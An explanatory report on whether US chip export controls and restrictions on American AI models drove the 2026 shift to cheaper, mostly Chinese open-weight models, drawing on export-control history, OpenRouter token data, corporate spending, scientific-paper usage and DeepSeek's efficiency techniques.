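# Did chip and model access controls drive the shift to open-weight AI models?

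## What the United States restricted, and what an open-weight model is

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, with the stated aim of keeping powerful computing away from the Chinese military. In June 2026, it also cut off foreign access to two American AI models, one of which became available again about three weeks later. Over the same years, many users moved to cheaper, mostly Chinese models that anyone can download. People disagree about how much the restrictions contributed to this shift, and some doubt that they had much effect.

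### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program for combining them. During training, the developer's computers go through trillions of tokens of text. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, on average about three quarters of an English word, and is the unit that models process and providers bill for. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and they contain nearly everything the model has learned. Stored at two bytes each, 70 billion weights make a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap external drive.

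With a closed model, the developer keeps that file on its own servers or those of a licensed host. Customers send requests, get answers and pay by the token. The developer can alter the model, refuse a customer or shut down the service. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models mostly work this way. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have done with many of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and train it further on their own data. The developer can later delete its own download page, but people who already have copies can keep using them.

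Many users of open-weight models never download the weights. They pay a hosting company by the token, much as they would pay OpenAI. But several hosts can offer the same model, so they compete on price, and a customer who loses access to one can switch to another.

An open-weight model is less open than an open-source one. Open-source software comes with the code a programmer needs to rebuild it. The equivalent for a model would include the training code and a full account of the training data, under a licence that lets people use the result as they like. A few developers meet most of this standard, including the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, with its OLMo models. Most publish the weights and a technical paper but keep the data private, and some attach conditions to the licence. The user of a typical open-weight model can therefore run and change it, but could not rebuild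 it from scratch.

### Why training and use both need advanced chips

Developers need chips both to train a model and to run it to answer requests, which is called inference. For a popular model, inference can use more chips than training.

A common rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and inference at about two. Take the 70-billion-weight model again and train it on 15 trillion tokens:

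6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training, and a well-run project might get 40% of that. At that rate, a thousand H100s would need about six months to train the model. Inference takes only 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, but the total grows with every customer. Once the model has processed 45 trillion tokens for its users, three times the number it was trained on, inference has taken as much computation as training did.

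The chip also needs a large store of very fast memory beside it, because it reads the weights repeatedly as it produces an answer. Nvidia's H200, the H100's successor, has 141 gigabytes, which is barely enough for this one model's weights and far too little for the largest models, which operators spread over many chips. A company that cannot buy advanced chips therefore has trouble both making a good model and serving it to customers.

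### The chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the chip controls. Most of its rules require the seller to apply for a licence rather than banning sales outright. The chance of approval depends largely on the review policy BIS sets: a "presumption of denial" is close to a ban, while "case-by-case review" leaves approval possible. The rules also cover goods made outside the United States with American technology, so they can apply to Nvidia's chips, which are manufactured in Taiwan.

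Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes an uneven expansion of US chip controls since 2022. The expansion has been uneven partly because Nvidia has repeatedly designed slower chips that fall just under the legal limit, and the US government has then changed the limit. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) notes that the October 2023 update restricted the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for China after the first round of controls.

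| Date | Measure | What it barred or changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced computing | Required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. Also restricted Americans from helping Chinese plants make such chips. |
| October 2023 | Update | Extended the limits to the A800 and H800, and to sales in third countries for companies with headquarters in China or Macau. |
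| December 2024 | Memory and equipment rule | Added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and more chipmaking equipment, including some made abroad. |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with countries in tiers, and for the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. |
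| April to August 2025 | H20 restriction and reversal | Required a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next slower chip for China. The administration then agreed to let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. |
| January 2026 | H200 policy | Loosened the controls: case-by-case review replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips. |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Required a licence to supply chips to data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. |

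The December 2024 rule covered high-bandwidth memory, which a Chinese firm would still need to supply data to a fast processor of its own design. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* interprets this as an attempt to close off workarounds. The rule made an exception for limited exports to less advanced factories so that American suppliers could keep selling older technology.

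On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal rescission later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The remote access rule of November 2026 formally rescinded it, although accounts often say that the Trump administration did so in May 2025.

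That last rule addresses a years-old gap: the 2023 update stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips through other countries, but did not expressly stop them from renting time on chips that someone else owned. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links the gap to a sudden rise in chip imports by Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where operators built data centres to sell computing power into China. BIS now says the 2023 rule covered such rentals all along, although its earlier advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), was that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations.

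However the courts rule on that, between 2023 and late 2026 a Chinese developer that couldn't legally get the best chips at home could often rent them abroad. Arguments based on a Chinese chip shortage need to account for these rented chips.

Under the new threshold, a data centre needs a licence once it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Investing News Network estimates that this equals roughly 750 H100s or H200s. By the arithmetic above, 750 H100s would take about eight months to train the 70-billion-weight model, so the rule leaves room for modest projects but very little for the largest ones.

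### Where chip sales to China stand in December 2026

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, and BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026 to allow the sales on paper. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied as they passed through the country. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

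In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the obstacle was largely Beijing, which had restricted H200 imports to push its technology companies towards Chinese chips. In August it allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licences. The two companies' American licences were thought to allow up to 100,000 chips each (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), but most of those had to stay outside the mainland.

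By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s apiece, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter. Both figures come from Reuters reporting that Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* relays, and the first rests on unnamed sources. If they are anywhere near right, American law was no longer the main thing keeping H200s out of Chinese data centres. (Beijing's wish to do without American chips may itself owe something to the earlier controls, which makes the blame hard to divide.)

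On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. She said it had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October, but she did not give a reason for the halt or say whether it was permanent. Jensen Huang, the longtime chief executive and the most vocal advocate of selling to China, had resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. It is unclear whether the halt will continue now that he is back.

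Nvidia's newer chips were never approved for sale to China, and the H200 is already two generations behind the current Rubin family. The administration did not grant the company's request to sell its Blackwell generation there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Renting chips is also getting harder. By 26 November, Nvidia had reportedly put some orders from data centre operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia on hold until Washington explained how to get a licence.

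Smuggling is harder to measure. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. But he said Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it suspected of diverting them. Any count of China's computing power based only on legal sales will be too low by an unknown amount.

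### Controls on models

An AI capability can be kept from someone by denying them chips or by denying them the finished model. Either a government or the company that owns the model can impose the second restriction.

The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced closed models, but did not restrict published weights. BIS never enforced the requirement, and the November 2026 rule removed it (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 did take effect, and led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

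Company rules are older and more common. OpenAI and Anthropic both leave mainland China off the list of countries they serve. A firm may set such a limit for legal, commercial or security reasons, and might well keep it even if there were no government controls. A Chinese programmer who cannot open an OpenAI account has lost access to an American model, but that alone does not show that a US export rule caused the loss.

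Neither kind of control works the same way on an open-weight model, because once people have downloaded the file, there is no single provider a government could order to shut it off.

### Release and adoption

The claim that American restrictions "drove the shift to open models" combines two decisions by different people. A developer decides whether to publish a model's weights (release), and a user decides whether to work with a given model (adoption). For example, DeepSeek releases a model by posting its weights online, and a company in Jakarta or Ohio adopts that model when it builds its customer service on it.

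The reasons a laboratory releases an open-weight model can be completely different from the reasons people use it. A Chinese laboratory might publish its weights because it lacks the chips to serve customers itself, while a company in Ohio picks the model because it costs a tenth as much, without ever considering export controls. In that case the controls changed what was available to users without changing how they chose. Alternatively, the laboratory might always have meant to publish, while the user switched for fear of losing an American service. Figures on how many tokens people run through open-weight models are evidence about adoption, but they provide very little evidence about why anyone released the models.

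For either decision, the effect of a restriction is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. What would have happened is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it directly. Suppose the company in Jakarta moved from an American closed model to a Chinese open-weight one in July 2026, just after the June suspension. If it had already decided in May to switch because of the price, the suspension had no effect on it, despite the timing. If it would otherwise have stayed with the American model, the suspension caused the switch. If it would have switched in December anyway, the suspension brought the change forward by five months, a smaller effect than the timing suggests.

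There are three competing explanations for the shift to open-weight models. The first is that chip controls left Chinese developers short of computing power, which pushed them to publish their models so that other people could run them on their own chips. The second is that users turned to open weights because they had lost access to American models or feared that they would. The third is that price, performance and developers' business strategies drove the shift, and that much the same shift would have happened without any restrictions.

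## How far use has moved to open-weight and cheaper models

Use of open-weight models rose steeply in 2026, though the size of the increase depends on the measure. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for software developers, open-weight models now process most of the tokens. They bring in a much smaller share of the revenue, and many large companies are still only testing them. No single count covers all AI use, so any estimate of the shift has to combine partial counts.

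### OpenRouter's token counts

Most published figures come from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account and passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model. Customers can switch models easily, so OpenRouter's figures shift quickly after new releases and price changes.

OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A year earlier the weekly total was 7.18 trillion, and only one of the nine most-used models was Chinese. By November 2026 six of the nine were Chinese, and those six processed 111.16 trillion tokens, compared with 19.21 trillion for the three American models. For the following week, etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026) reports a total of 252 trillion tokens, of which the leading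 Chinese models processed 165.94 trillion. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 alone processed 100 trillion, about 40% of the total.

OpenRouter's count omits customers who buy directly from a developer or through a cloud company, and everyone who uses ChatGPT or another consumer app. These groups probably make up most of the American labs' business, so omitting them makes open-weight models look more popular than they are. The count also omits companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines, which has the opposite effect. OpenRouter's data cannot show which effect is larger. The platform is also fairly small. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates its annualised revenue in July 2026 at $140 million.

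Aubakirova's *State of AI*, a 2025 study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, provides a baseline for the earlier period. Chinese open-weight models' share of the tokens rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. The "global usage" in that headline refers only to traffic on OpenRouter.

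### Why published shares conflict

Published figures for Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter in February 2026 range from 6% to 61%. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gives 6 to 13%, apparently from the American broadcaster CNBC. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* also relies on CNBC, but puts Chinese models above 30% of traffic in every week from 8 February, with a high of 46%. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reports 61% of "total token consumption" in data from 24 February.

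If the highest week reached 46% of all traffic, 61% must be a share of something smaller, most likely the tokens that went through the most-used models, which OpenRouter ranks publicly. It is less clear what the 6 to 13% range measures. It is close to the 11% average that The Decoder gives for 2025, so it may describe the days before 8 February, or outlets may have copied it from one another without its definition.

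The choice of denominator matters so much because a few heavily used models carry most of the Chinese traffic. In the week to 22 November, the six Chinese models in the top nine had

111.16 ÷ 210 ≈ 53% of all tokens

111.16 ÷ (111.16 + 19.21) ≈ 85% of the top nine's tokens

Both figures are correct. Models below the top nine processed another 80 trillion tokens, which the weekly news reports do not divide by country. Some of those models must also be Chinese, so the Chinese share of all traffic is at least 53%.

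Counting only the top nine models also distorts week-to-week changes. In the last week of November, the American total appeared to fall by 27%, to 13.94 trillion tokens. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 7.39 trillion and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 6.55 trillion, which add up to that total. The count therefore included only two American models, down from three the week before. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 4.33 trillion tokens, narrowly missed ninth place, which went to a Chinese model with 4.37 trillion. If Nemotron had made the list, the reported American decline would have been about 5%.

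Other published figures differ because they cover all open-weight models, not just Chinese ones, or leave out traffic that their compilers could not classify. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) uses the top nine as its denominator. Tunguz uses tokens from named models that he could class as open or closed. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, by Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, uses all weekly tokens.

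| Period in 2026 | Published share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 6–13% Chinese | Uses on OpenRouter, undefined | Global Times |
| From 8 February | 30–46% Chinese | OpenRouter traffic | The Decoder |
| 24 February | 61% Chinese | "Total" tokens, probably of the leading models only | Gülen |
| April | 52% Chinese | Tokens of the top nine | CodeSOTA |
| Early June | 69% open-weight | Tokens of named models | Tunguz |
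| Late September | About 60% open-weight | All weekly tokens | Walker |
| 16–22 November | 53% Chinese, at least | All weekly tokens | Calculated from Yicai Global |

Chinese models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from roughly a ninth in 2025 to more than half in November 2026.

### A smaller share of a much larger total

A lab can lose share and still gain customers if the market grows fast enough. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated how many of OpenRouter's weekly tokens went to the closed models of four American labs (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI). The last column below shows the tokens that went to all other models.

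| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Four labs' closed models | Their share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

The four labs' share fell by almost two thirds, but their volume grew about 39-fold (13.19 ÷ 0.34). "Everything else", which is mostly open-weight models but includes other companies' closed ones, grew about 236-fold. Nearly all the fall in share came in the first half of 2026, when the four labs' volume almost tripled and "everything else" grew about sixteenfold.

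If the four labs had kept 64% of the market, they would have processed about 37 trillion tokens in that July week instead of 13 trillion. The difference of 24 trillion doesn't measure the business they lost, because customers might not have paid the closed models' prices for much of that use.

Some customers did switch from closed to open-weight models. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told CNBC that this saved millions of dollars. But Lisk (2026) studied 27 weeks of OpenRouter data and found that, when prices change, users mostly switch to another model of the same type, open or closed. On average, a 1% rise in one product's price raised use of another product in the same group by about 0.13%, and the effect across the two groups was much smaller. That fits a market in which open-weight models took on a lot of new work.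 It is weaker evidence of what users do when a much better open model appears, because the estimate measures responses to price changes.

American labs' growth on OpenRouter may have stalled since July. Top-ranked American models processed 21.8 trillion tokens in the week to 13 September, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and 19.21 trillion in the week to 22 November. Total traffic rose from 127 trillion to 210 trillion tokens between those two weeks. The American counts omit lower-ranked models, so total use of American models may not have fallen.

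### Tokens and money

Open-weight models accounted for about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens in autumn 2026 but only 26% of its customers' spending. The gap is wider at Vercel, which hosts web applications and runs a similar service called AI Gateway. Open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from 13% in April to 56% in August, but they accounted for only 14% of August's spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Anthropic's share of spending hardly changed as this happened. It was 64% in August and had not dropped below 61% in any month since December.

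Walker also gives average prices, which allow a rough estimate of weekly spending. In January 2025, OpenRouter processed about half a trillion tokens a week at an average of $0.77 per million, or roughly $0.4 million. In late September 2026, it processed 164 trillion a week at $0.14 per million, or about $23 million. Tokens grew more than 300-fold and spending about 60-fold. If closed models took 74% of the September spending, they earned around $17 million a week, over forty times what customers spent on all models at the start of 2025.

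Token counts also overstate how much computing some models do. Since February 2026, most of OpenRouter's traffic has come from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a longer task. An agent fixing software may resend the same code and instructions at every step. The host can store its calculations for the repeated part and charge a very low rate for reusing them (a "cache read"), but OpenRouter still counts those tokens.

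Yicai Global reported that cache reads made up about 90% of the token volume of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash in September, at around 0.6 US cents per million tokens. At that rate, a trillion tokens cost about $6,000. A model can therefore top the weekly ranking on traffic that earns its hosts very little, and a few customers running agents that use many tokens can noticeably change the totals.

### Downloads and derivatives

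Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model weights, more than American models did. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead*, a weaker source that cites Stanford University's AI institute, gives 17.1% for Chinese models and 15.8% for American ones in the year to August 2025. Both sources put Chinese models ahead, but they may define the shares differently, so the difference between 17% and 41% is not a reliable growth rate.

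Downloads are only loosely related to use. A company might download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while a testing program downloads the same file every night. Customers who pay a hosting company to run a model don't download anything. The site doesn't include closed models, so its figures can show people moving from Meta's open-weight Llama to a Chinese model, but not from Claude to a Chinese model.

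Derivatives, which developers produce from an existing model, usually by training it further on specialised data, are somewhat better evidence because making one takes some work. Developers have made more than 200,000 from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, and BestHub reports that 63% of new derivatives start from a Chinese model. These figures don't measure how many of the derivatives anyone uses.

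### What companies spend and report

The shift looks much smaller in ordinary companies' spending. Ramp, a firm that handles corporate cards and expenses, can see what its customers pay AI suppliers. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told IT Brew in August 2026 that business spending on open-weight models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate, but he didn't think it threatened the leading American labs. He said adoption tended to jump when a new Chinese model attracted publicity, as DeepSeek's did in early 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did in July 2026.

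Expense data probably undercount open-weight models. A company that runs DeepSeek's weights on rented servers is billed by a cloud provider, and the bill may not mention DeepSeek. Moving a task to a model that costs a tenth as much also shows up as a fall in AI spending, even if the amount of work stays the same.

The executives IT Brew interviewed were mostly still experimenting with open models. Scott Likens, an AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, said clients often asked about them but that he did not yet see them in use "at scale". SmartBear, a software company, was testing whether it could send some of its requests to open models. Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, was also exploring them but mainly used models from Anthropic and Amazon, because it cared more about releasing products quickly than about cost. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said interest was stronger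 among regulated businesses such as banks and hospitals, which may need to keep data on their own machines, and among companies with enough traffic for the cost of each request to matter.

There are too few interviews to show how common any of this is, but they suggest why OpenRouter's figures are so much higher. Its customers are mostly developers who can try another model in an afternoon, while a large company has to review security and contracts first.

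### Language models in scientific papers

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, counted the models that scientists report using in their papers. Dunivin searched the full text of 21 million articles, published up to June 2026, for 98 families of language models, each made up of all the versions under one name, such as GPT or Qwen.

Searching for a model's name can return irrelevant passages. For example, "Solar" is a language model but usually means the sun's energy, and authors often mention models they never used. Dunivin therefore trained two classifiers, small programs that sort passages of text. One checked whether an ambiguous name referred to the model, and the other checked whether the authors had used the model in their research. DeepSeek-V4-Flash provided the training examples by labelling 1,500 passages for each task, after researchers had compared its labels with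 their own on 150 passages. The finished classifiers agreed with DeepSeek's labels 92% and 89% of the time, respectively. A third classifier removed statements in which authors disclose that they used ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting or searching the literature.

This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin separated the 40% that used a single family of models from those that used several. The multi-family papers are weak evidence of preference because their authors didn't have to choose one family, and a paper comparing ten models will usually include an open one for completeness. In 2026, 87.2% of multi-family papers included an open model.

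In 2026, open-weight models accounted for 44.0% of papers that used a single model family. OpenAI's GPT family accounted for 44.2%, down from 80.9% in 2023. Qwen rose to 22.0%, half of the open-weight total, and Chinese families together made up 60.5% of that total. Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, and models from the French company Mistral were at just 0.8%. Llama fell more steeply in papers that compared several families, from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3%.

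Dunivin then looked at where authors worked, using the 48,129 single-family papers for which a database gave the first or last author's country. The estimates below adjust for research field and publication date.

| First or last author | Used a Chinese open-weight model, 2023 | Used a Chinese open-weight model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% |
| Chinese name, no Chinese institution found | 0.6% | 15.4% |
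| No China link found | 0.3% | 9.2% |

The gap between the first and last groups in 2026 is 27.9 percentage points. But papers from Chinese institutions used other open-weight models less often than papers with no China link did (15.0% against 18.5%). Dunivin concludes that a general preference for openness cannot explain the pattern, because Chinese institutions would then also use Llama and Google's Gemma more.

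But the growth extended beyond China. Across these 48,129 papers, the open-weight share rose about 23 points, from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in 2026. Papers from Chinese institutions contributed 10.2 points of the rise, and papers with no China link contributed 9.2.

The database listed an affiliation country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, so most of those papers were left out of this part of the analysis. That helps explain why the open-weight share is 35.8% here and 44.0% in the full set.

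Dunivin's data record which models scientists used but not why, so they cannot show how much of the 27.9-point gap arose because OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve mainland China. A scientist in Shanghai may have other reasons to choose Qwen. It may handle Chinese text better, cost less through a local cloud company, or already be in use among colleagues. Chinese rules or the university's purchasing policy may also favour a domestic product.

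Two results slightly narrow the possible explanations. Authors with Chinese names but no Chinese institution mostly work where American models are available, yet they used Chinese open-weight models 6.2 points more often than authors with no China link. Language or professional networks may account for that, although names are a poor guide to either. Lack of access might also explain why Chinese scientists avoid closed American models such as GPT, but it doesn't explain why so many of them prefer Qwen to open American models such as Llama, which they could download just as easily.

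Papers also lag behind practice, because researchers choose a model months before they publish. Dunivin's data end too early to show any effect of the June 2026 suspension.

### Where "open", "cheap" and "Chinese" come apart

All the measures show that use of open-weight models has grown and that Chinese developers supplied most of the growth. The size of the shift varies by measure, from more than half of the tokens on two developer platforms to a marginal part of company spending in Ramp's data. Many models are only one or two of open, cheap and Chinese, though people often describe the shift as a single move to models that are all three.

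OpenAI's Luna is a cheap, closed American model. When OpenAI discounted it between 27 July and 14 August 2026, its daily tokens on OpenRouter rose 13.8-fold, mostly by drawing usage from other labs' models, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. In the second week of September, Luna was the most-used model on the platform. Many customers evidently wanted a low price and did not mind that they could not download the weights.

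Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI presented as open-weight, is not especially cheap. Its price per token was about half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but well above that of several slightly weaker models. Taboga notes that K3 also used about twice as many tokens as the typical model on a standard set of tests, which offset part of the saving.

By Walker's figures, about a third of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter go to models from outside China, or roughly a fifth of all the platform's traffic. One of these models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, is American and free to use there. American-headquartered companies also process 44% of the tokens that go to Chinese-built models, so using a Chinese model doesn't necessarily mean using a Chinese service.

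A chip shortage in China could help explain why Chinese labs publish their weights, but not why customers adopted Luna so quickly. Fear of losing a service should favour any downloadable model, so it would not explain why Llama's share of scientific papers fell while Qwen's rose. A low price can attract customers to any model, open or closed, Chinese or American.

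## The view that chip controls pushed Chinese developers to publish their models

One view is that American chip controls led Chinese laboratories both to develop the cheap models that customers adopted and to publish the weights. The argument is that laboratories that could not buy enough chips learned to do more with the ones they had, and that they published weights because they lacked the capacity to serve users worldwide themselves.

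*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, made an early case for half of this view, that the controls pushed Chinese developers to train models more efficiently. It appeared that January, days after DeepSeek's R1 model shook stock markets. It argued that "Scarcity fosters innovation" because engineers who could not add more chips had to find ways to train with less computing, so the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. The argument depended on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate, and it did not explain why DeepSeek would publish what it had built.

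Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says that Chinese researchers feared being cut off after the 2022 controls, and that open source became "a pragmatic choice for rapidly accelerating progress through shared knowledge". The essay hedges its causal claims, saying that scarcity "likely incentivized" the efficient designs and that tighter controls "correlate" with faster Chinese chip production. Hugging Face is a site for sharing model weights, so it has an interest in openness.

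### Scarce chips reward efficient designs

A laboratory that cannot buy more chips can do a fixed amount of computation each month, so it can improve its models only by using that computation more efficiently. Many of the methods that make training cheaper also make the models cheaper to run, and competition leads developers to pass some of the savings on to customers.

In May 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek priced its V2 model at 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices soon afterwards. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that the price still left a small profit, which he attributed to lower costs from new model designs.

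Three techniques accounted for much of the reduction in computation. The first, mixture-of-experts, splits a large part of the model into many small networks, called experts. For each token, a routing step scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. A model can therefore have a very large number of weights but use only a small part of them for each token.

DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, shows how much this saves. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion weights in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives

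6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If all 671 billion weights worked on every token, the total would be about 6.0 × 10²⁵, or 18 times as much.

The design reduces computation but not memory use, because any token may be routed to any expert. At one byte per weight, V3's weights alone take up 671 gigabytes, which would fill almost five H200s. The experts also sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data.

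That was a particular problem on the H800, the chip DeepSeek used, because Nvidia had slowed the links between chips to get under the American limit of the time. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a scheduling method that transfers one batch of data while the chips calculate on another, which hides most of the waiting. Few Chinese design choices are so closely tied to the terms of an American rule.

Low-precision training stores and multiplies numbers in fewer bits. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8 bits instead of the 16 that developers commonly used, which halves the space those numbers take up and lets the chip perform about twice as many operations a second. Rounding errors can build up and spoil a long training run, so DeepSeek kept the more sensitive calculations at higher precision.

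Compressed attention memory mainly makes a model cheaper to run. As a model writes, it refers back to every earlier token. It stores a set of numbers for each token so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and together these form the key-value cache. With long texts and many customers, the cache can fill the chips' fast memory. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores a short compressed version instead. This cut the memory needed to between 5% and 13% of what the usual design used, according to the introduction to Liang's interview, so each chip could serve more people.

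### What V3's $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek reports that V3's full training took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The main stage took less than two months on 2,048 chips.

These figures fit the model's stated size, though some people doubted them. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training stage gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second. That is about a third of the H800's peak 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a large training run.

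*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse. Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours to train on the better H100, 11 times as many as V3. It also used 11 times as many weights per token (405 billion against 37 billion) on a similar amount of text, so V3's use of fewer weights per token is enough to explain nearly the whole gap in GPU hours.

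The $5.576 million is the cost of one successful training run. It excludes earlier research and trial experiments on designs, algorithms and data, as DeepSeek notes in its report. It also excludes salaries and, apparently, the cost of the separate reasoning model used to help train V3 in its final stage. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, had 10,000 Nvidia A100s, and ChinaTalk quotes an analyst's guess that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 newer chips. If that guess is even roughly right, DeepSeek was short of chips only compared with the largest American companies.

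### DeepSeek's models in 2026

DeepSeek took the same approach further in its V4 series, released as a preview in April 2026. The figures below come from its technical reports, including *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), except those in the last column, which come from applying the rule of thumb.

| Model | Total weights | Active per token | Training tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
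| V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Flash needed less computation than V3, but in DeepSeek's own tests its base model beat the base model of V3.2, a later model in the V3 line, on most benchmarks. V4-Pro activates only 3% of its weights for each token. V4-Flash and V4-Pro both store each expert weight in 4 bits instead of 8.

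The largest savings come with long texts, which matter for agents. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much key-value cache, so a host could fit about ten such conversations into the memory that one used to take.

### Efficiency explains cheapness, not openness

The controls probably strengthened the incentive to build mixture-of-experts models, but they did not create it. Google described a large model of this kind before the 2022 controls, and the French company Mistral released one while facing no chip restrictions. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), links the design's popularity in China to the chip limits and notes that Mistral had used it earlier.

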